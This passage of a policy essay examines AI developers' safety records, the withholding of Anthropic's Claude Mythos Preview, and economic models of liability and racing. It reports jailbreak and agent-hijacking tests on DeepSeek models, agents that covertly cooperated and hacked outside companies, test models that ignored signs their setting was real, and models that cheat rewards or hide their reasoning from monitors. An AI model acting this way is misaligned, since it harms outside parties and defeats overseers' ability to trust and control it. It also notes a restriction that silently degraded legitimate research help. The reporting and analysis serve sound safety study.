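xAI first limited image generation to paying users, which critics called making money from abuse. In mid-January X said it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal. The Post found that American users could still make them in the Grok app. xAI also advertised new safety jobs. But in February it lost Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who had led its research and safety work, as Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*.

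The scandal may even have helped xAI commercially. Daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December, and the app rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's rankings to the top ten. Musk credited Grok's up-to-date information, and some of the growth may have had nothing to do with the images, but there is no sign that the public punished xAI. The earlier worked example relied on the assumption that a scandal drives customers away, but a company that sells itself as edgy may gain some.

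### What regulators did about Grok

Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's new restrictions but said the investigation would continue (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. The European Commission and California's attorney general also opened investigations, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. The US federal government took little action, as Branch (2026) observed in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*.

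On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI, the company that had built Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in the case, so it could pursue only the social network X. According to a timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom then audited how X and Grok behaved, narrowed the investigation in October to X's duties on illegal content and user complaints, and had still not reached a decision.

The European case is open too. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far mentions Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X or closely connected to it. A new European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that more rules will help if the authorities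 don't enforce existing ones.

None of this seems to have changed xAI's practice much. By the summer it belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, so it could no longer be considered a small firm. The index's experts still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, though xAI refused to answer the survey and may have hired people without telling anyone. FAR.AI's July result for Grok 4.5 is harder to explain away.

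### DeepSeek and the American evaluation

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1, a model that solved reasoning problems about as well as OpenAI's best public model and cost much less to use. DeepSeek explained at length in the accompanying paper how it had trained R1, but wrote little about safety tests.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST published the results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluators added a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model drops its safeguards, to openly malicious requests. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

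They also tested hijacking, in which somebody plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working on a user's task. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. The White House had told CAISI to study Chinese models and the state of international competition, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objected that CAISI had found no sign of malicious behaviour or stolen data. This is true, but a model that obeys a criminal is dangerous whatever its maker intended. Hartford attributed the poor results to DeepSeek spending less on safety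 training. That is a reasonable defence of DeepSeek, but in making it Hartford concedes that a later entrant had less safety capacity.

Hartford also complained, more convincingly, that CAISI tested no older American models, which might have done just as badly. Without them, nobody can tell from the figures whether DeepSeek was careless or merely a year or two behind its rivals. He also said that OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, is very easy to jailbreak. CAISI did test a version of gpt-oss, but its summary gives only one figure for all the American models together.

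CAISI tested weights it had downloaded, not DeepSeek's own chatbot service, as Ticong (2025) noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. By then, DeepSeek had published its own safety evaluation in the R1 paper, which Nature printed eight months after the model's release. DeepSeek rated the model without filters as moderately safe, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the filters used on its own service. Those filters don't come with the downloaded model, so CAISI's method reflects how many people use R1, though it is not a fair test of the chatbot.

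Some of DeepSeek's poor record may therefore come from publishing weights rather than from being new. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst in a comparison of how AI models behave as agents. The two explanations are hard to separate because most of the strongest open models come from younger Chinese companies.

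DeepSeek also reaches new capabilities later than the leading developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put DeepSeek's April 2026 model about eight months behind the best systems. If that gap lasts, a leading developer that withholds a capability has roughly eight months before anybody can download a model of similar general ability.

### Large companies with poor records

Google was also late with its safety documentation. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a brief safety document about three weeks later, half the delay for Grok 4's. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made to governments at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Unlike xAI, it had a large safety staff who could have written the document on time.

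Meta had the money and people to do well but still rated poorly in every edition. The experts faulted it for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury verdict, and for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. It rose to fourth place in 2026 partly because it published a more detailed safety framework and did more testing.

Anthropic shows that a newcomer can do better on safety than larger companies. It was small when it kept Claude private in 2022, and it now leads the index in five of the six areas, though its grade is only a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause development.

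Events soon after the index appeared made the leaders look worse. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the agents communicated and worked together beforehand, and reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

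Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet when setting up the tests. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged in September that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had got into three companies.

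Keeping a dangerous test off the internet is a basic part of safety capacity, and the best-rated companies failed to do it. The July grades don't reflect this because the experts considered evidence only up to 3 June. But the incidents don't justify ranking these companies below xAI or DeepSeek. A developer that rarely tests its models for hacking ability is unlikely to have such an accident, and one that discloses little may have had accidents it never reported.

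### What predicts care better than size or age

People who had left OpenAI started both Anthropic and xAI. Both companies raised billions of dollars and began well behind the leader, yet they ended up near opposite ends of the index. A difference in their founders' stated worries about AI doesn't explain the gap, because Musk had warned about the technology for years before he started xAI.

Their customers may be part of the reason. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which would drop a model that leaks passwords or embarrasses them. Musk wanted ordinary users to spend more time with Grok, and sexual content served that aim. But Mistral also sells mainly to businesses and came last, so customers can't be the whole explanation.

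A company's position in the race seems to matter too. Google rushed Bard out when it was behind, and xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report while it was trying to catch up. The companies with the worst grades in 2026 were all behind the leaders in capability. Anthropic is the exception, since it trailed OpenAI for about three years with no comparable lapse on record.

The best predictor is probably whether a company has someone with both the staff to find problems and the authority to stop a launch. At X and xAI, people gave warnings, but no one with power acted on them. Google had plenty of reviewers when it released Bard, but its leaders overrode their objections. Uber had no manager responsible for the risks of road testing. Even the better-rated companies are weak here. The index's experts criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its safety advisers, and couldn't tell who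 at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

This explanation is partly circular, since companies earn marks on the index for these same arrangements, and nine companies are too few to settle the question. But investigators and reporters documented the failures involving Bard, the Uber crash and the Grok images without using the index, and those failures fit this explanation better than one based on company size or age. An incumbent that holds back can't count on a company like Anthropic taking its place, because it doesn't control who launches next.

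## Claude Mythos Preview: a frontier model withheld in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its best model, as it had with the first Claude in 2022. It now had much more to lose from a bad launch. It had become one of the leading developers, it sold mainly to businesses, and it would go public later that year.

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code attackers use to take advantage of those flaws. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. OpenAI had heard about Anthropic's chatbot through rumours in 2022, but this time Anthropic publicly described what its model could do while letting only selected defenders use it.

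### What the model could do

Anthropic had spent a few weeks using the model to search for flaws in software. It reported thousands that developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

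Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it too. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

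Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could therefore say only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, not whether it would get into a well-defended one.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

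Anthropic said it feared for economies, public safety and national security if such abilities spread to people who would misuse them. An attack on a hospital that investigators traced to Claude would also have severely damaged Anthropic's reputation. As with Google's chatbots, the company had reason to hold back both to prevent harm and to protect its reputation.

### How soon others caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and to outside developers the next day. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. The 1.3-point difference is too small to mean much.

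In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both models then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

Anthropic's restraint kept a model of this general strength from the public for about two weeks. But OpenAI did not offer everyone the ability that most worried Anthropic. GPT-5.5 came with filters that blocked risky cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI kept its less restricted models for vetted defenders. GPT-5.4-Cyber was available to them from 14 April, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview on 7 May.

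The companies disagreed about whether such filters were good enough. Anthropic said in April that it still had to develop safeguards that could block its model's most dangerous output. A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that existing kinds of safeguard were enough for a broad release of current models, and that versions of them would probably be enough for the more powerful models OpenAI was about to launch. In its announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI did not say how often the filters failed. FAR.AI found in July that the safeguards of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had held, which gives OpenAI's position some support.

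OpenAI had already introduced its programme for verified defenders in February, so it did not copy Anthropic's restraint. There is also little sign that it exploited that restraint. Nearly 200 partners had tried GPT-5.5 before its release, so OpenAI must have been preparing the launch for some time, though it could still have chosen the date with Anthropic in mind.

OpenAI criticised the idea behind an invitation-only scheme, writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. This is a fair objection to Glasswing. A small software company outside the project benefited when Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fixed flaws in their software, but it couldn't use the model to find flaws in its own. By October Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach, with three tiers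 of access that security professionals could apply for.

It is less clear whether Google had a model comparable to Mythos Preview. As a Glasswing partner, it could use Mythos Preview without having such a model of its own. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had finished the simulated network attack by July, but not whether any of them was Google's.

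Developers of open-weight models were further behind and showed no such restraint. In June the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.2. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Attacks with open models were also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6, though DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far.

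The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement. The British and American testers found that it completed 17 steps of the network attack on average, about as many as Opus 4.6, but finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It was far weaker at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed reported, although it had by far the weakest means of preventing misuse.

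By the end of the year, the standard that had seemed alarming in April was out of date. On 2 December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulation AISI had built.

### Nine weeks to a public version

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem.

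Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect one about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, only to Glasswing partners.

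Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

Anthropic used its delay better than Google used its own in early 2023, when Google released Bard over its reviewers' objections. Anthropic was also in a hurry, and wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". But that haste mostly hurt customers with harmless questions, especially biologists, rather than potential victims of an attack.

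At first Fable 5 gave worse help with some AI research without telling the user, a restriction that was hard to defend. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball as calling the restriction "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the model to tell users when it applied the limit.

A more serious problem came on 12 June, three days after the launch, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using either new model. Researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.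 The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon technique revealed nothing dangerous. Every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interfered with ordinary debugging more often. If Anthropic was right about the danger, it made its product worse mainly to reassure the government. That is closer to pure reputational caution than withholding Mythos Preview was.

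### Marketing, or a shortage of computing power?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how good the product is. Critics made this point about GPT-2 in 2019, and Glasswing gave them more grounds for it. The announcement named Anthropic alongside Apple and Microsoft, and participants would pay for the model once the free credits ran out. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a departure from how companies had previously released such models. The model's abilities were doubted widely enough for Ho (2026) to compile the public evidence on them in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*

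AISI's tests show that Anthropic did not invent the danger, and developers have patched the flaws that the company described in detail. Anthropic surely welcomed the publicity, but marketing alone is a poor explanation for withholding the model, because a public launch would also have brought publicity, along with many more customers.

The argument about computing power is stronger. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens (chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Those prices were four to five times GPT-5.5's, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Fable 5 cost less than half as much, yet Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then remove it until the company had enough capacity. A general release of Mythos Preview in April would probably have strained Anthropic's computing capacity.

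However, Anthropic could have rationed the model by price, roughly as it did in June, when customers who paid by usage got full access immediately. A shortage of computers also doesn't explain why Fable 5 blocked hacking requests from people willing to pay for them. Most likely, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the danger, and gave up less by doing so than it seemed to because its capacity was limited.

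### *The Oracle's Gambit* and the value of a head start

A developer can give defenders a new model before everyone else, or keep it from defenders and attackers alike. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares these choices with a public release, using a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and decides how many weeks only the defender will have the model. The defender and attacker then race to deal with software flaws.

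The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker can also work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Each week, a player attempts one step, whose chance of success depends on the model. A step with a chance of *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average.

For Mythos Preview, the study puts the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 31% and of writing an exploit at 26%. An attacker therefore needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or seven weeks. The same sum for each policy, with Opus 4.6 as the older model, gives these averages for a single flaw:

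| Policy | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side gets Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides get it | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender gets it | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A public release speeds up both sides, but it saves the attacker more time. Only early access lets the defender finish first on average.

In the full game, too, the gap between the two sides' models mattered more than how good the models were. When Landolt and colleagues moved both sides from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses barely changed. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker only Opus 4.6, the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26 and the defender's losses fell by more than a quarter.

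The researchers then weighed this benefit against what the laboratory lost by waiting. The best head start was 24 weeks when there were two flaws and typically 12 weeks when there was one. Early access remained the best policy in 95% of 150 runs in which they varied the estimates of the models' abilities.

The number of days is not very reliable. GPT-5.1 estimated the chances of success from test results while playing five kinds of security expert. Nobody had data on the cost of delay, so the researchers chose a value. They say the study identifies a strategy, not a precise duration. The strategy is better supported, because patching takes more steps than attacking. In one practical example, Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

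Landolt and colleagues model only one laboratory and leave competition between laboratories to future work, which is the study's biggest gap for judging unilateral restraint. In their game, the defender's head start ends when the laboratory chooses, but in practice a rival can end it sooner. A 168-day window from 7 April would have run until 22 September. GPT-5.5 appeared on day 16, with filters, and Kimi K3 on day 100, without effective ones. Kimi K3 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so defenders with Mythos Preview still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

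The study also leaves out safeguards. Filtering Fable 5 let Anthropic sell the model to the public while keeping most of its hacking ability from attackers, so the defenders' head start did not simply end after nine weeks.

It is unclear whether the head start was long enough. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote that a flood of critical flaws disclosed in "Black October" marked the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on the people responding to them looked like a sign that the system was working. A disclosed flaw may be one that a defender found in time.

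### Models that staff doubt they can release

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because people might misuse it. By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were also worried about what newer models might do on their own. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

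Some of the concern is about training. Developers reward a model for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safeguards. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but according to Mills' sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

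Employees and outside researchers were debating whether the companies should stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. Others thought researchers could solve the problems. Several employees feared executives would put profit first. The accounts are anonymous, but they come from many people, and neither company denied them in its published reply.

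OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The record supports Anthropic on this point. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models, so a company can harm outsiders with a system it has not released. Internal use also means a developer has much less reason to regret holding back than Anthropic did in 2022. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A company that can use a model for such work may pull further ahead of its rivals without selling it.

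## What economic models and field evidence say about one firm's restraint

What Anthropic achieved by withholding Mythos Preview depended partly on its rivals, which *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves out. Economists have studied such rivals for decades, first in industries such as oil drilling and more recently in AI. Much of the older work starts from the fact that firms with few assets have little to lose in court, because a court can't take more from a company than it owns.

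### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Lawyers call a person or company "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects behaviour. A firm with assets *y* might cause an accident that does harm *h*, which is greater than *y*. The more the firm spends on care, *x*, the lower the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. Society does best when the firm minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the firm never pays more than *y* for an accident, so if it cares only about its average costs, it minimises *x + p(x)y*.

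In Shavell's example, a firm with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm the same as one that does $30,000, because it can lose only $30,000 either way. Suppose effort worth $4,000 would cut the chance of the $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. The effort would be worthwhile for society because it would prevent $5,000 of expected harm, but the firm wouldn't make it because it would save only $1,500. A firm would need more than $80,000 in assets to benefit from making the effort.

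The firm may also enter a business it should stay out of. Without the precaution, the business causes $10,000 of expected harm, of which the firm counts only $3,000. If the business earns $5,000, the firm will go ahead, although the expected harm is twice the earnings. An AI company in this position would test its products too little and launch some that it shouldn't.

Shavell showed that the problem is milder when the law excuses firms that took proper care. Taking care then frees a firm from the whole payment, rather than only making the payment less likely. In the example, the precaution would be worthwhile for any firm with more than $40,000. But this works only if courts know what proper care is, and in 2022 nobody had settled that for chatbots.

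Clearview fits the model well because it lacked the cash to settle with the people whose faces it had collected and handed over shares instead. The leading AI developers fit it less well, since the model concerns how a firm's assets compare with the harm it might do, and several of these developers are now very rich. But even a rich firm may have too little to lose when it comes to the worst harms. Shavell also described an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, and a large company whose AI might cause a catastrophe is in much the same position.

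### Did small firms take over dangerous work?

If poor firms can ignore part of the harm they do, dangerous work should move to them when courts become stricter. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this in the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules were changing. They studied workplace hazards that cause disease only years later, because the delay gives a company time to arrange its affairs to avoid paying. They concluded that large companies were moving such work into separate firms. Che and Spier (2008) report in *Strategic Judgment Proofing* that Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to this practice.

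Che and Spier report that after an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf Aquitaine decided to give up ownership of its oil before shipping it to American refineries. They also report that owners of large taxi fleets in New York often split them into many companies with two or three cab licences each, so that an accident victim could recover very little money.

Later studies have not settled whether the pattern is general. Che and Spier call the evidence mixed and cite a 2002 study by Brooks, who found that the oil industry responded to greater liability by bringing more of its work in-house. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares toxic releases across American states as their laws changed. Strict liability, under which a polluter pays even if it was careful, made releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but there were not necessarily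 more of them.

Judson Boomhower, an economist who studied oil drillers in Texas, objected that all such work compares states, industries or firm sizes that also differ in other ways. Large firms, for instance, may have fewer accidents because they are more experienced, not because they have more to lose. He needed a case in which small firms suddenly had to pay for more of the harm they caused.

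### The Texas insurance rule

In June 2001, the Texas legislature required every oil and gas producer to hold a bond, a form of insurance that pays the state if the producer goes out of business and leaves environmental damage behind. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the change to measure how bankruptcy protection had affected the industry.

The state had good reason to worry. When a well stops producing, its owner should plug it with cement to protect groundwater, and plugging costs thousands of dollars. An owner that closes down first leaves the public with an "orphan well". Boomhower's thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), includes an earlier version of the study. In it he found that the smallest firms, which together produced a fifth of the oil and gas, had left almost all the orphan wells and committed 95% of the rule violations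 in the field. In 2001 and 2002 Texas failed to collect about two thirds of the fines it imposed on the industry, most often because the company had closed and had no assets.

Producers could previously avoid the bond, and most did so by paying a $100 "Good Guy Fee", which was available to those with an acceptable record. Under the new rule, a firm with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of a bond's value each year, but could charge more than 10% to 15% if a firm was financially weak or had a bad safety record. A firm with a $25,000 bond would pay $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%. The rule therefore cost the most for firms that insurers thought were most likely to leave damage behind.

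Each firm had to comply at its next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state set the renewal dates, so firms could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that renewed just before the rule took effect with those that renewed just after, and compare bonded with unbonded firms in the same month.

Many small firms left. The exit rates below, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, cover firms that were already producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to February.

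| Size of firm, by output | Left in the year before | Left in the year the rule took effect | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

In Boomhower's main estimates, an extra 5 to 7 percent of firms exited. Exits then fell below their earlier level, either because the weakest firms had already left or because the rule had pushed out some firms that would soon have left anyway.

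Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Many of the better oil and gas leases went to new operators. Of those held by the smallest 60% of firms, 12.8% changed operator in the year the rule took effect, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, so the state's oil output fell only slightly.

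The damage fell sharply. Firms closing down left about three orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of the water protection rules fell by a little under a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers accounted for the improvement, while large ones showed no meaningful change. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs.

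Boomhower checked these results against neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such change. The estimates for exits and orphan wells barely moved, but the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%. The evidence on blowouts is also weaker because he could not reliably match blowouts to companies and had to use statewide totals. Other rule changes in Texas at the time were mostly procedural and are unlikely to explain the improvement.

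This is strong evidence that having little to lose makes firms less careful, but weaker evidence about what happens when a careful company holds back, because in Texas the work moved from small firms to large ones. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied movement in the other direction and found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue. The wells go on producing about as much as similar ones, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

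This is displacement in the same sense as with chatbots, because production continues under an owner that takes less care. *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized firms* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2026) reports that the data come from four states and that the transfers may also save some costs. Unlike an oil company that gets rid of a liability by selling an old well, however, Google tried to keep the researchers who left to found Character Technologies. An AI startup also usually hopes to become a large company, so it has more of a future to protect than the owner of a nearly dry well.

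### A race between teams of unequal skill

Developers also watch one another, which drillers have less reason to do. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build an extremely powerful AI in which safety slows a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and then extends it.

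Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would ruin everyone, so a winner with a safety of 0.25 leaves a 75% risk of disaster. Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, or their enmity, *e*, which is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as the disaster.

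Suppose every team knows the others' skill and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s − d*, and its payoff then equals that level. If it accepts defeat, it gets *(1 − e)s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. It will accept defeat as long as *(1 − e)s* is at least *s − d*, which means *s* is at most *d/e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore *d/e*, or 0.25 with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8.

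Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the typical lead. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum *m* that is no larger than *e*, the average gap between the first and second of *n* teams is *m/(n + 1)*, and the average risk of disaster is *1 − m/(e(n + 1))*. With *m* at 0.6 and *e* at 0.8, the risk is 75% for two teams, 81% for three and 88% for five. Raising *m* to 0.8, so that skill counts for more relative to the speed lost to safety, lowers the risk for two teams to 67%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about where they stand.

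The same arithmetic shows what might happen if the leader is more careful than its lead allows. If the leader of two teams with the figures above publicly commits to a safety level of 0.35, its rival can win with just under 0.15, and the risk rises from 75% to about 85%. If the leader commits to 0.6 instead, the rival can win with nearly 0.4, and the risk falls to about 60%. The leader loses the race in both cases. A little restraint increases the risk because it lets a less careful rival win, but if the leader holds back enough, the rival can be careful too and still win. A third team close behind would leave the rival much less room to be careful.

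All this assumes a race with a finishing line and a large prize for crossing it first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, accepted that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety but doubted that there is always such a prize. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research, and it knows more about the market and the law. AI development may also be a race without an end, in which companies try to stay ahead. Google's recovery after Bard suggests that coming second harmed it less than its executives feared in 2023. But companies act on what they expect, and those fears led Google to hurry.

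### Gan's model of three laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much one laboratory can achieve by slowing down alone. The paper considers the period between the arrival of an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

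A laboratory's payoff is the product of three terms:

*e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)*

The first term is the chance that no laboratory causes a catastrophe, where *H* is the danger that builds up across the industry. The second discounts later arrival, where *T* is the number of months the laboratory takes and *r* is its monthly discount rate. In the third, *Π* is the prize for commercial leadership, *p* is the laboratory's chance of winning it, and *B* is what its business is worth even if it loses.

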